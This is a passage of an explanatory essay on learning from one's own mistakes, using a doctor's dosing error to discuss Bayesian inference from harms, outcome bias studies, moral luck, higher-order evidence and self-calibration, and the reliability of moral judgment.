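# Learning from One's Own Mistakes: What They Are Evidence Of, and Whether to Keep What a Harm Has Taught

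## What a mistake is, and how it differs from a bad outcome

Learning from one's own mistakes means changing how one thinks or acts after finding that one has acted wrongly. Psychologists study it in individuals, and management researchers study it in organisations. Philosophers ask when it is rational and what it permits, and computer scientists build programs that improve by correcting their errors. In the broad sense these fields share, an agent is anything that uses information to choose among actions. A person is an agent, and a hospital or a computer program may be one too. An agent that finds it has acted wrongly faces two questions. The first is whether the mistake is evidence of a false belief about the world, a bad way of deciding, poor reliability, or a flaw of character. The second is whether the agent may keep and use what it learned by doing harm.

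### The doctor's case

A doctor approves a dose of a blood thinner for a man with an irregular heartbeat. The drug prevents clots but can also cause bleeding. The kidneys clear much of it from the blood, so patients with weak kidneys need less, and doctors at her hospital are supposed to check a recent kidney test before setting the dose. Two days later, the man bleeds internally and nearly dies.

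The doctor's *policy* is the rule by which she chooses an action in each situation, whether or not she has ever put it into words. She might, for example, give the standard dose if the kidneys are healthy and half the dose if they are weak. A *credence* is a degree of belief, from 0 to 1. Before the bleed, her credence that this man would tolerate the dose may have been 0.98. *Evidence* is whatever she learns that bears on a claim, including the chart, the test and now the bleed. The standard rule for updating on evidence is *conditionalization*, which sets her new credence in a claim equal to her earlier credence in that claim given the new evidence.

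The bleed alone doesn't show whether she made a mistake. A *mistake* is a choice that was wrong given what the agent knew or should have known, whatever came of it. A *bad outcome* is a harmful result. Suppose she read the kidney test, found nothing wrong and gave the dose that the guidelines recommend, and the man bled because of a rare sensitivity that no available test detects. That is a bad outcome without a mistake. Now suppose she was in a hurry and never opened the test, which showed failing kidneys. In that case, a mistake led to the harm. If she never opened the test but the man's kidneys happened to be fine and he went home well, she made the same mistake, with the same information in front of her, but nothing in the result would prompt anyone to look for it.

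The doctor who skipped the test did not know that the kidneys were failing, but she should have known, because the figure was a click away and checking it was her job. Ignorance is only sometimes an excuse, and philosophers disagree about when. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* cites an argument that someone who believes an act is wrong has no excuse for doing it, even if she does not know that it is wrong. Something similar seems true of facts. A doctor who believed that the kidneys were weak and gave the full dose anyway could hardly excuse herself by saying that she had not seen the figure.

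*Wrongdoing* is a mistake that wrongs someone. The patient had a claim on his doctor's attention, so skipping the test wronged him. If she had misread the label on her own headache tablets, she would have made a mistake but wronged nobody. It is harder to say whether she wronged the patient who went home well after an unchecked dose. She exposed him to a risk he had not agreed to, and arguably that is enough to wrong him.

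After the bleed, she might revise any of four things. She might change her beliefs about the drug, concluding that it causes bleeding more often, or at lower doses, than she thought. She might change her policy for setting doses, for instance by refusing to sign any prescription until she has read the test result. She might lower her estimate of her own reliability. Perhaps she used to think she overlooked a result once in a thousand prescriptions and now suspects it is once in a hundred, though her record would be a better guide to that than one case. Finally, she might revise her values. If she didn't check the result because she wanted to get home, and knew what she was risking, she gave her own evening too much weight relative to a stranger's safety.

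Choosing the wrong explanation can harm later patients. A doctor who skipped the test and then blames the drug will stop prescribing a useful medicine and keep skipping tests. A doctor who read the test correctly but halves every dose after seeing one patient's rare sensitivity will leave some later patients at risk of stroke. Computer scientists face a similar problem, called credit assignment, when a program has taken many steps and only the final result is good or bad.

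The second question arises even if she gets all this right. She has learned something about the drug, or about herself, that may make her next patients safer. But she learned it through another person's injury, and he never agreed to her learning that way.

### From harm to carelessness

How strongly does a harm indicate a mistake? Consider first a hospital reviewer who knows only that a dose harmed a patient. Suppose that careless decisions harm 10% of patients and careful ones 2%, and that 20% of decisions are careless. In a thousand decisions, then, 200 are careless and harm 20 people, while 800 are careful and harm 16. Of the 36 harms, 20 followed carelessness, which is 56%. Bayes' rule gives the same result in a line:

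P(careless | harm) = P(harm | careless) × P(careless) ÷ P(harm) = (0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.02 × 0.80) ≈ 0.56

The vertical bar means "given". Bayes' rule is a theorem that relates probabilities to one another. Conditionalization is the further rule that one should adopt the result as one's new credence. A reviewer who learns only that the harm occurred should therefore raise his credence in carelessness from 0.20 to 0.56. Carelessness is now more likely than not, but a hospital that disciplined a doctor after every harm would still punish a careful one 44% of the time.

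If careless decisions harm 3% of patients instead of 10%, and nothing else changes, they harm 6 people while careful ones still harm 16. The probability of carelessness after a harm is then 6 in 22, or 27%, only a little higher than the 20% before the harm. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the two harm rates, which is easiest to see in odds. Before the harm, the odds of carelessness are 1 to 4. With rates of 10% and 2%, the ratio is 5, and the odds after a harm become 5 to 4. With rates of 3% and 2%, the ratio is 1.5, and the odds become 1.5 to 4. The severity of the harm is not part of this calculation. A death is stronger evidence of carelessness than a bruise only if carelessness raises the rate of deaths by a larger factor than it raises the rate of bruises.

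Good results are evidence too, though very weak evidence in this example. At the original rates, 964 of the thousand patients come to no harm, and 180 of those had a careless doctor, so an uneventful recovery lowers the probability of carelessness only from 20% to 19%. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, observed that we do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. That is a sensible use of investigators' time, but a hospital that examines only its harms will miss 180 of its 200 mistakes, and it will also investigate 16 decisions that involved no mistake.

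If the reviewer opens the computer log and sees that the doctor never looked at the kidney test, he no longer needs the bleed as a clue, because he is already nearly certain that she skipped it. The doctor usually needs that clue less than a reviewer does, since she can remember what she did. But her memory has gaps, and she may be unsure whether she read the result carefully or only glanced at it, so the reviewer's reasoning is still of some use to her.

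The bleed can still change her mind about the drug. If the drug is new and she thinks bleeding rates of 2% and 6% are equally likely, one bleed raises her credence in the higher rate to 75%. If it is an old drug whose rate doctors have established over many thousands of patients, one more bleed should hardly change her estimate. Baron and Hershey made the point with playing cards. Someone who draws a card learns a little about the deck if its composition is unknown, but nothing if the deck is ordinary and the card is put back.

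### Outcome bias

People do not follow this arithmetic very well. Baron and Hershey wanted to know whether people judge a decision by its result even when the result carries no information about the decision. When a judge does not know what the decision maker knew, a bad result can be fair evidence that she ignored a warning. With nothing else to go on, Baron and Hershey thought it reasonable to presume that a disaster such as a space-shuttle accident came from a bad decision. But if the judge already has all the relevant information the decision maker had, the result adds nothing to what he knows about the decision, and any influence it still has on his verdict is *outcome bias*.

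In their first experiment, the researchers asked 20 undergraduates to rate the quality of the thinking behind 15 medical decisions, on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man died. Each student rated both versions, with other cases in between, and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably shrank the gap. The researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but outcomes still biased their ratings.

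The students may have assumed that the physician knew things the questionnaire left out. The bias shrank from 0.80 points to 0.48 when the patient made the decision himself, which suggests that some of it may have been reasonable inference about hidden knowledge. But it did not disappear, and in a later experiment the researchers replaced the medical decision with a gamble. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, decided by a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the choice to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200, their ratings still depended on how the gamble would have turned out. They rated that choice at 15.1 if he would have lost and 9.3 if he would have won.

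In the last of the five experiments, the better decision had the worse result. Each of 111 students imagined a partner who would choose between two decks of cards on behalf of both, with $20 each for a red card. One deck was ordinary, and the other, the mystery deck, had an unknown proportion of red cards. In one version, the partner draws a red card from the mystery deck, then switches to the ordinary deck and wins again. In another, she draws a black card from the mystery deck, switches, and loses again. The second partner reasons better, because a black card is a reason to leave an unknown deck and a red card is a reason to stay with it. Yet after the wins, 13 students became more willing to let the partner choose for them and 1 became less willing. After the losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

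Baron and Hershey found only a partial explanation. After a death on the operating table, people notice the risk of death more and give it more weight than they would have beforehand. This explained some of the effect when physicians made the decision, but none that the researchers could detect when patients did. Some students also wrote as though good luck were a lasting trait of a doctor. In a fourth experiment, the researchers told students that the physician did not carry out the operation and had no information beyond what the students had read. The students still predicted slightly lower competence after one unlucky result, by about 3 points on a scale of 100.

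The original finding was influential but came from only twenty students. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 people online, and published their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. Each participant saw only one version, so nobody could recall an earlier rating and repeat it. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure, a much wider gap than in the original study. Most participants thought that the outcome *should* count, so for them the bias cannot be a lapse from their own standard. Only 44 said that it should not count, and they showed the bias too, rating the decision 1.71 after success and 0.96 after failure. Neither study included a group that read the case without an outcome, so it is unclear how much success raises the rating and how much failure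 lowers it.

All these participants judged other people. Baron and Hershey suspected that people judge their own decisions the same way, growing smug after good luck and reproaching themselves after bad, but they did not test this. If they were right, the doctor will tend to go beyond the 56% or the 27% that the evidence warrants, especially when the injury is bad. They advised analysing the decision again from the standpoint of the person who made it, at the time. A colleague who reads the chart only up to the prescription, and does not know what followed, cannot be biased by the outcome.

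### Moral luck

Blame raises a problem beyond whether somebody decided well. Two drivers, Sally and John, leave a bar equally drunk. A child stumbles in front of Sally's car and dies, while John gets home safely. Many philosophers have supposed that people blame Sally more. Most people also accept what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls the Control Principle, which holds that we can be morally assessed for something only to the extent that it depends on factors under our control. Sally did not control the child's stumble, so blaming her more than John conflicts with this principle. Bernard Williams gave the name *moral luck* to the apparent result, that correct moral judgments of a person can depend partly on luck. Thomas Nagel, whose reply to Williams made the problem famous, distinguished several kinds of moral luck. Sally's is *resultant* luck, or luck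 in how things turn out.

The evidential account is an attempt to remove the conflict by treating the result as a clue to how careless someone was. We rarely know how drunk a driver was or how closely she was watching the road, but a driver who has killed someone is more likely to have been going fast than one who has not. Similarly, a harmed patient is more likely to have had a careless doctor. On this account, the extra blame Sally receives is for carelessness that we infer from the death. Rosebury (1995) defends a view of this kind in *Moral Responsibility and "Moral Luck"*, arguing that everything that seems to require moral luck can be explained without it.

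The example of the drivers is a sharp test of the account because it stipulates that they were equally careless. The death is therefore not evidence of any fault in Sally that John doesn't share. If the extra blame rests on inference, it should disappear once people take in the stipulation, and any that remains must come from something other than evidence.

In *No luck for moral luck* (2019), Kneer and Machery used two stories to test whether people blame someone more when the same act turns out badly. In one, a mother leaves her two-year-old beside a filling bath for five minutes to answer the telephone, and returns to find him either drowned or still standing where she left him. In the other, a toymaker uses paint from a supplier with a history of lead contamination and does not test it. Either the paint is clean or three children die. When participants read both endings and rated both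 agents, 87% blamed the two mothers equally and 83% blamed the two toymakers equally. In each story, 89% judged the two acts equally wrong.

The result was different when each participant saw only one ending. People who read that the child drowned rated leaving him at 6.0 on a seven-point scale of wrongness, against 5.2 among those who read that he was safe. The two groups gave similar answers about what the mother had known and believed, but those who read about the drowning put the probability of an accident at 59%, against 47% in the other group, and agreed more strongly that she should have seen the danger. In Kneer and Machery's statistical analysis, the higher estimate of risk accounted for the harsher view of her negligence, which in turn accounted for part of the difference in wrongness. In the toymaker story, it accounted for nearly all of the difference in wrongness and blame.

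This is close to what the evidential account predicts, except that people seem to infer how dangerous the act was more than what was in the agent's mind. Kneer and Machery still call the inference an error, and attribute it to *hindsight bias*, the tendency to think an event was more probable than it looked beforehand, once one knows it happened. Negligence depends on the risk at the time of the act, which the outcome does not change.

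Their diagnosis may be too severe in the bath case. Participants did not know how often a two-year-old climbs into a bath within five minutes, and the story's ending gave them one observation. On the usual Bayesian model for estimating a rate, someone whose earlier opinion carried the weight of about eight observed cases would estimate the risk as 11 points higher after a drowning than after a safe return, roughly the gap participants showed. If the act was riskier than they had thought, it was already riskier when the mother did it, and a parent might have been expected to know that. The same reasoning would require participants to raise their estimate for the lucky mother too, and people who saw both stories did treat the mothers alike. This defence fails where the judge already knows the risk, as with the 8% in the heart-surgery case, and there the shift is bias.

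Punishment fits the evidential account less well. Even when people saw both endings, only 64% thought that the two mothers deserved equal punishment, and only 55% thought so of the toymakers. Inferred negligence explained part of the difference but left much of it unexplained. Some reasons to punish by results have little to do with what an individual deserves. Courts often cannot find out what a person knew, and tying the penalty to the damage may give others a clearer warning. So a hospital might discipline a doctor whose patient bled, and not a colleague whose identical lapse did no harm, without judging the first doctor more careless.

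A survey does not settle who is right about blame, either. Hartman argues in *Accepting Moral Luck* that the one of two reckless drivers who kills someone is more blameworthy, and disagreement from a majority of participants does not refute him. Michael Zimmerman's view, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, keeps something of both positions. On his view, Sally is responsible for more than John, because she is responsible for a death, but not to a higher degree.

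If the doctor skipped the test, she was as careless as she would have been had the patient recovered, and she has the same mistake to correct. But his bleed gives her an injury to answer for, which a lucky colleague does not have. Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own and feels a regret that no bystander could share, because he was the one who did it. Williams called this *agent-regret*, and it may bring a wish to make amends. Even if the doctor read every test correctly, she can feel it, visit the man and offer what help she can. It would be a mistake for her to treat the strength of that feeling as evidence that she had been careless.

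## Past mistakes as evidence of one's own reliability

When the doctor discovers that she never opened the kidney test, she learns that she made a mistake about one patient. The mistake may also be evidence that she makes more mistakes than she thought. If she does, she has some reason to be less sure of what she concludes from the next patient's chart, even though the first patient's bleed has no effect on that chart or on the next patient's kidneys.

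Philosophers call evidence about how well someone has reasoned *higher-order evidence*. When a doctor chooses a dose, the patient's chart is *first-order* evidence, because it bears directly on the dose. She can get higher-order evidence from her past mistakes, from a colleague who reads the same chart differently, or from noticing that she has not slept for 36 hours. Philosophers disagree about whether any of this higher-order evidence should change her confidence in the dose, and if so by how much.

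### The pilot short of oxygen

The usual example is a pilot, called Aisha in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*. She is flying a small, unpressurized plane and wants to know whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She knows that her dials and maps strongly support one answer or the other, and she correctly calculates that she has enough. Then she checks her altitude and realises that she is at risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning while they still feel clear-headed. She knows that pilots who do this kind of calculation at this altitude get the right answer only half the time.

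It would be reckless of her to head out over the Pacific, and many philosophers conclude that she should no longer be confident about her fuel. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Of the pilots who do this kind of calculation at this altitude, only half reach the right conclusion.
2. Apart from the calculation itself, Aisha has no reason to think that she is doing better than the others.
3. She may not use the calculation to show that the calculation is sound.
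4. So, as far as she can legitimately tell, the chance that her conclusion is right is one half.
5. Her credence in a claim should match her best estimate of the chance that it is true.
6. So her credence that she has enough fuel should be about 0.5.

The story stipulates the facts about Aisha and the other pilots, so the dispute is over premises 3 and 5. Without premise 3, Aisha could argue that her dials do support her conclusion, so the thin air cannot have affected her, but this is a poor way to check for hypoxia. Without premise 5, she could grant that her calculation is no more reliable than a coin toss and still be confident of its result.

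This kind of doubt is also unusually personal. A colleague on the ground who reads Aisha's dials and does the same calculation has no reason to doubt the answer. By contrast, once someone learns that a red lamp is shining on a wall, the wall's looking red no longer gives anyone a reason to think it is red.

### Re-calibration

How far should a credence fall? Roush (2017), in *Bayesian Re-Calibration*, answers with a rule. She starts from a person's *calibration curve*, which gives, for each level of confidence, the probability that a claim the person holds with that confidence is true. If someone is right a share y of the time when her credence is x, her credence should become y. In symbols, where q is the claim, P is her credence and PR is objective probability:

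P_new(q) = P_old(q | P_old(q) = x and PR(q | P_old(q) = x) = y) = y

In the derivation, a doctor knows that her credence in a diagnosis is x, and that when her credence is x, the objective probability of the diagnosis is y. It seems to follow that the objective probability is y. (This inference is not strictly valid, but Roush shows how to avoid the inference with a slightly different premise.) By the Principal Principle, which the philosopher David Lewis formulated for chances, people's credences should match what they take the objective probabilities to be. Conditionalization then makes y her new credence.

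Suppose a doctor looks up 100 diagnoses of which she was 95% sure and finds that 80 were right. If her confidence had been accurate, the chance of 20 or more errors would have been about one in ten million, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation. The next time she is 95% sure of a similar diagnosis, she should lower her confidence to 80%. She needs a separate record for diagnoses of which she was only 60% sure, because psychologists find that people tend to be overconfident when they are very sure and underconfident when they are less sure. The correction will therefore sometimes raise her confidence. She should apply it only once, because looking up her record at 80% and adjusting again would count the same mistakes twice.

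When a doctor's record is much shorter than a hundred cases, her earlier opinion of her own reliability should still count for something. Statisticians often represent such an opinion with a *Beta distribution*, whose two numbers work like a tally of past successes and failures. A doctor with a Beta(19,1) opinion of herself thinks as though she had been right 19 times and wrong once, so she expects to be right 95% of the time. If she then checks ten verdicts and finds 6 right and 4 wrong, she adds them to the tally to get Beta(25,5), and her expected reliability falls to 25/30, or 0.83. This is well above the 0.60 she would get from the ten verdicts alone. If she had started with a tally of 190 successes and 10 failures, the same ten verdicts would have lowered her expected reliability only to 0.93. If she had started with Beta(19,1) and found only one new mistake, it would have fallen from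 0.95 to 0.90.

Roush extends the rule to people who do not know whether their reasoning has gone wrong. In her example, a pilot is 99% sure that she can reach an airport fifty miles beyond her planned one, and half of the people at her altitude get hypoxia. If she is unaffected, 0.99 is the right credence. If she is affected, she has no idea how far off she is or in which direction, and the average of the possible values is 0.5. Her new credence should be 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.745. If 70% of people at that altitude got hypoxia, it should be about 0.65.

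### Keeping to the first-order evidence

Some philosophers think Aisha should stay confident, because her dials do support her conclusion and her oxygen supply doesn't affect how much fuel is in the tank. Thomas Kelly took a similar position on disagreement in 2005, arguing that someone who has thoroughly examined the evidence on a question need not change her mind merely because an equally capable person disagrees. He later came to think that both the evidence on the question and the disagreement itself count. Michael Titelbaum argued in 2015 that a rational person can never be mistaken about what rationality requires of her in her situation. In his phrase, "mistakes about rationality are mistakes of rationality." He assumed that it is always irrational to hold a belief while thinking that one ought not to hold it, a state philosophers call *epistemic akrasia*. If Aisha could rationally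 conclude that her evidence forbids a belief it in fact requires, she would have to either drop the belief, against her evidence, or keep it and be akratic.

On views like these, Aisha may disregard the altimeter if she did the calculation correctly. But pilots who miscalculate feel just as sure that they got it right, so the permission is of little use to any pilot.

Maria Lasonen-Aarnio argued in 2014 that evidence of bad reasoning does not defeat beliefs about the world. Suppose that Aisha's dials and maps logically entail that she has enough fuel. When she looks at the altimeter, she gains evidence and loses none, so her total evidence still entails that she has enough. If rationality requires people to believe what their evidence entails, she must still believe it. Anyone who thinks that she must also suspend judgment is therefore committed to thinking that rationality requires her to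 break one of its own requirements. Writing an exception into the requirement does not help, because she could get evidence that she has misapplied the amended version too. Ranking the requirements raises the same problem about the ranking. If some final rule is immune to such doubts, it is unclear why the original requirement couldn't have been immune too. On Lasonen-Aarnio's view, Aisha should be confident that she has enough fuel, and should also doubt that her evidence supports this. In later work, Lasonen-Aarnio added that one can still criticise a pilot who carries on regardless, because she shows a disposition to ignore warnings, and that disposition will usually serve her badly.

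Sliwa and Horowitz, in *Respecting All The Evidence*, object that a view like this would let people invent a good track record for themselves. In their example, an anaesthetist named Anton correctly works out that his patient needs dose B. The hospital chef then tells him that his frittata contained mushrooms that impair reasoning, and that doctors who have eaten them choose the right dose only 60% of the time. The mushrooms are in fact harmless, but Anton doesn't know that. If he may remain confident about dose B, he may be just as confident about every other dose he chooses that day. By evening he can conclude from his long list of "correct" doses that the mushrooms had no effect on him, though he has checked those doses only against his own judgment. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*. The objection is serious, and it also applies to anyone who keeps a record of her mistakes. A doctor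 can learn how reliable she is from her record only if she can tell which judgments were right without just making the same judgments again.

### Whether calibration throws evidence away

Matching credence to reliability also has a drawback, which Roger White pointed out in 2009. He considered a simple version of the rule, on which a person's credence in any conclusion she draws should equal her expected reliability. On this version, once she has drawn a conclusion, her evidence for it makes no further difference to her credence.

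Sliwa and Horowitz show why this is a problem. Anton's colleague Anna reads the same chart, wrongly concludes that dose A is right, and hears the same confession from the chef. Under the simple rule, Anton should be 60% confident in B and Anna should be 60% confident in A, and both are fully rational despite her mistake. The problem is worse when nobody has eaten any mushrooms. Under the simple rule, someone with no reason to doubt herself can look at evidence that makes a claim 80% likely, misread it for the first time in her life, and become 80% confident that the claim is false without having done anything irrational.

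Sliwa and Horowitz propose a different rule, *Evidential Calibration*. A person's expected reliability determines how confident she should be, but her evidence determines which conclusion she should be confident in. Under this rule, Anton and Anna should both be 60% confident in dose B. The rule preserves the difference between them, and an observer could use it to work out what Anna should have believed. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* observes, Anna has no means of following it. She would have to know that the chart favours B, which is what she got wrong.

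Anna could follow Roush's rule. It also keeps some of the first-order evidence, since a doctor who was 95% sure and a doctor who was 60% sure look up different points on their curves. But the rule relies on each doctor's own reading of the evidence, whether or not she read it correctly, so White's point still has some force. David Christensen reasonably answers that a person who misreads the evidence and then responds properly to a warning about her reliability has got one step right, though her final belief need not be fully rational. Anna doesn't undo her mistake in reading the chart by becoming less confident, but she would make things worse by ignoring the warning.

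### What a person has to set aside

All these forms of calibration assume that we cannot use a piece of reasoning to show that the same reasoning is reliable. Philosophers call this premise *Independence*, and it is hard to state precisely. Christensen's *Formulating Independence* begins with Alicia, who solves a logic puzzle about birthdays and is 99% sure of her answer. She then learns that someone has slipped her a drug. People who take it feel clear-headed but get about 30% of such puzzles wrong, and Alicia has made these mistakes herself at parties. Christensen thinks her confidence should fall to about 70%. She must not reason that the drug did not affect her because her answer follows from the clues.

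Christensen thinks she would go too far if she ignored the clues altogether. He imagines working out the shares of a restaurant bill with a friend who is normally just as good at it, and getting a different answer. If he knows that his friend is bad at sums with sevens in them, and the bill has three sevens, he may take that into account and keep more of his confidence, even though the figures on the bill are the evidence they disagree about. So he may use facts about the evidence and about his own reasoning, such as how complicated it was and how alert he felt, without relying on the reasoning having been correct.

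Christensen settles on a test of this kind. A person should set aside the direct support her evidence gives her conclusion and ask how likely the conclusion is to be true, given how confident she was when she reached it and what she knows about her reliability. Her final credence should reflect the answer. He tries this on a doctor called Freny, who uses one blood test to rule out two diseases, the first by a simple inference and the second by complicated statistics. She then learns that she has taken a drug that impairs only statistical thinking. Christensen's test correctly implies that she should remain confident that her patient does not have the first disease, but become less confident about the second. Similarly, a doctor whose past mistakes all came from skipping kidney tests has little reason to doubt how she reads an X-ray.

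### A conflict with conditionalization

Schoenfield, in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, argues that lowering one's confidence in these cases fits badly with Bayesian reasoning. Before take-off, an ideally rational pilot already has a view about what any set of dial readings would show about her fuel. Suppose that her credence in having enough fuel, given the readings she will in fact get, is high. It should be just as high given both those readings and the fact that she will be short of oxygen when she sees them, because the state of her brain has no effect on the tank. If she follows the standard rule for updating, conditionalization, she should therefore stay confident when she learns both things in the air, rather than drop to 0.5.

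Bayesians don't have this difficulty with faulty eyesight. Suppose a man is 50% confident that the wall next door is red. He sees a red-looking wall and becomes more confident, then learns that his colour vision is no better than chance and goes back to 50%. Conditionalization allows this because his evidence was how the wall looked to him, and he never thought its appearance would indicate its colour if his eyes were unreliable. Schoenfield asks whether the pilot could treat her reasoning in the same way, as an instrument that gives the reading "the dials support enough fuel". She would start undecided about what the dials support, become confident after doing the calculation, and become undecided again when she learned about the hypoxia.

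Schoenfield shows that this account undermines itself. If the pilot is undecided about what the dials support, she should still be undecided about the fuel after looking at them, and only the result of her calculation can change her mind. The dials alone therefore support neither answer. A pilot who has followed the argument knows this, so she can hardly judge, when she does the calculation, that the dials support one.

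Schoenfield suggests describing ordinary people instead of ideal reasoners. If an ordinary pilot is asked on the ground what certain readings would imply, she has no immediate answer, though she would reach one given time to think. In forming her immediate opinion, she can treat the result of careful thought as an instrument reading and discard it if her reasoning turns out to be faulty.

Roush's derivation faces a similar difficulty, because the Principal Principle does not apply to people who have learned about the outcome in some other way. Someone who has seen a fair coin land heads should not keep her credence in heads at 0.5. An ideal pilot is arguably in that position, because she can see what the dials support regardless of her calibration curve. A real pilot can find out what they support only by reasoning, which she has cause to doubt. So Roush's rule seems best suited to people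 who may have misjudged their evidence. That includes everyone who needs to learn from mistakes, but the restriction is a real concession, since Christensen and others have insisted that even ideal reasoners should respond to evidence that they have reasoned badly.

### Similar cases, repaired causes and doubtful reviews

A doctor who wants to use her record to judge her reliability must decide which past cases are similar enough to count. This is the *reference-class problem*. Suppose she made 60 of her 100 diagnoses by day and got 54 right, and made the other 40 after night shifts and got 26 right. Her reliability is 80% overall, but 90% by day and 65% after a night shift. If she has just finished a night shift, 65% seems the better figure. But suppose her patient also has kidney disease. Five of the 40 patients she diagnosed after night shifts had it, and she was right about only two of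 them. Those five cases are more like the present one, but they are too few for 40% to be a good estimate.

One solution is to treat the wider class as her earlier opinion and the narrower class as new evidence. She was right about 24 of the other 35 night-shift patients, or 69%. If she gives that figure the weight of 20 cases and then adds the five, she gets 63%. The choice of 20 is a judgment, and she should use a smaller number if she thinks kidney disease makes diagnosis a very different task. She should choose the weight and the reference class before she looks up which diagnoses were wrong. Almost every mistake has some unusual feature, such as a noisy ward or a confusing patient, so a doctor who chooses her reference class afterwards can excuse nearly all of them.

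The initial plausibility of the conclusion also matters. Roush imagines a dinner companion who is generally good at arithmetic and announces that each person owes $500 for an ordinary restaurant meal. His record with bills is no reason to believe him, because hardly anyone who reaches that answer will be right. Schoenfield makes the related point that someone who gets evidence that her reasoning was worthless should return to the credence she had before she reasoned. A pilot who was 80% confident that she had enough fuel before she looked at the dials should go back to 80%. The figure of 0.5 is right for Aisha only if she started with no opinion either way.

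Now suppose that the doctor traces 12 of her 20 errors to an outdated formula for kidney function, and replaces it. Her old record no longer describes how she works. If the formula caused all 12 errors and the new one causes none, she should now be right 92% of the time. But she may have misidentified the cause. If she is 75% sure that the repair worked, and would still be right 80% of the time if it didn't, she should expect to be right 89% of the time (0.75 × 0.92 + 0.25 × 0.80). If she then gets the next 20 diagnoses right, her confidence that the repair worked should rise to 98%, and if she gets only 15 of them right, it should fall to 20%.

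Andy Egan and Adam Elga argued in 2005 that nobody who knows what she believes can coherently think that her present beliefs on some subject are mostly false. They said that someone with evidence of such unreliability should conclude that she *has been* unreliable, and revise her beliefs for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-doubt objects that if she finds fault only with her past self, she has no reason to change what she thinks now. That result is partly right for a doctor who has repaired the fault. She need not discount the conclusions she reaches with the new formula, but she should recheck any that she reached with the old one and still holds. She should also keep a record of her repairs, because if she has announced four cures for her carelessness and kept making the same mistakes, she should not be 75% sure that the fifth has worked.

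The last difficulty is that she may have found her 20 errors by rereading her own charts. If she is an unreliable doctor, she may also be an unreliable reviewer, and some of the supposed errors may have been correct diagnoses that she misjudged the second time. Suppose that she is wrong a fraction e of the time in each role, and that her mistakes in one role are unrelated to her mistakes in the other. She will count a case as an error when either the diagnosis or the review was wrong, but not both, which happens in 2e(1 − e) of her cases. If that comes to 0.20, then e is about 0.11, and she should conclude that she made about 11 errors instead of 20. That is still more than the 5 she expected, so her doubt about her own review weakens the evidence that she is unreliable but does not cancel it.

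But the equation has another solution, at about 0.89. A doctor who was wrong nearly all the time, both in the clinic and in the review, would also count 20 errors. Reviewing the charts again cannot rule this out, but laboratory results or a colleague's reading could, just as a pilot could check for hypoxia with a fingertip oxygen meter. Without an outside check, the doctor has to assume that her thinking is better than chance. Christensen thinks it plausible that people are entitled to some trust in their own thinking by default, though evidence can weaken it. Assuming that her lapses are unrelated is also generous. If she skipped a kidney test because she thinks such tests are unnecessary, she will probably think so again during the review and not count the omission as an error.

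People can also doubt the principle that they should become less confident when they get evidence that they have reasoned badly. Able philosophers reject this principle, and their disagreement is evidence that its supporters have reasoned badly. But a supporter who gives up the principle for this reason seems to lose her reason for giving it up, because that reason depended on the principle. Elga responds by exempting the principle from its own scope. Christensen responds that people should keep following it even when they rationally doubt it, and he accepts that they will then sometimes be akratic.

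### From past moral errors to present ones

People can also ask how reliable they are as judges of right and wrong. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), Evan Williams argued that present-day societies are probably doing something terribly wrong without realising it, as many earlier societies did. Many people who kept slaves, for instance, saw nothing wrong with it, and they seem to have been about as sure of their moral views as people are now. Unless there is some special reason to think that the present generation is the first to get everything important right, later generations will probably find grave wrongs in what it does. Williams added that there are many separate ways to go wrong, such as being mistaken about who matters morally, what harms them or what others owe them. If a society had a 95% chance of getting each of ten such questions right, its chance of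 getting all ten right would be only about 60%.

One could reply that past societies are the wrong reference class. Many of their wrongs lasted because the victims had no say, and far more people can now vote, publish and go to court. If silencing victims was the main cause of past moral errors, many societies may have partly corrected it. But these changes don't give a voice to animals or people not yet born, who cannot speak for themselves. Earlier reformers could also have pointed to real progress while overlooking other wrongs.

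Another reply is that the argument relies on the faculty it calls into question. People have to use their present moral beliefs to count slavery as a past moral error, so if those beliefs are unreliable, the count is too. Elga made a related point about moral disagreement. Someone who sets aside all her moral beliefs to test them has too little left to judge their reliability, so she can only doubt some of them while relying on others. This seems right, but it does not refute Williams. People can keep the belief that slavery was wrong, which few now seriously question, and ask how so many could have missed it and what else they themselves might be missing.

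Deciding what to do about it is harder, because the argument does not identify the error. Someone who has 200 moral beliefs and is sure that exactly one of them is gravely mistaken should, on average, become only half a percentage point less confident in each. That is no reason to give up any of them, but it is a much better reason to look for the mistake. Williams recommended that societies put resources into the search and stay flexible enough to change course quickly once they find the error. Past moral errors were often convenient for those who made them, and the victims were often people whose opinions carried no weight, so a present belief with both features deserves more suspicion than one with neither.

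## Past failings as evidence of what one will do next

Suppose the doctor finds that she skipped the kidney test result for one patient in ten last year, and resolves to open every result from now on. How confident should she be that she will open the next one? She could predict this from her record, as a colleague might, which suggests she should be about 90% confident. But unlike tomorrow's weather, what she does depends partly on what she decides, so she could instead decide to open the result and expect to do it. If she has made up her mind to check every result, it sounds odd for her to say that she will probably check nine in ten.

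### The gambler's resolution

In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), Jean-Paul Sartre describes a gambler who has sincerely decided to stop. When he comes near the gaming table, he finds that his decision does not prevent him from playing. He remembers making it, but it is now only a fact about his past, and he will have to decide again if he is to stay away. Suppose he also knows that he has sworn off gambling ten times and gone back within a month nine times.

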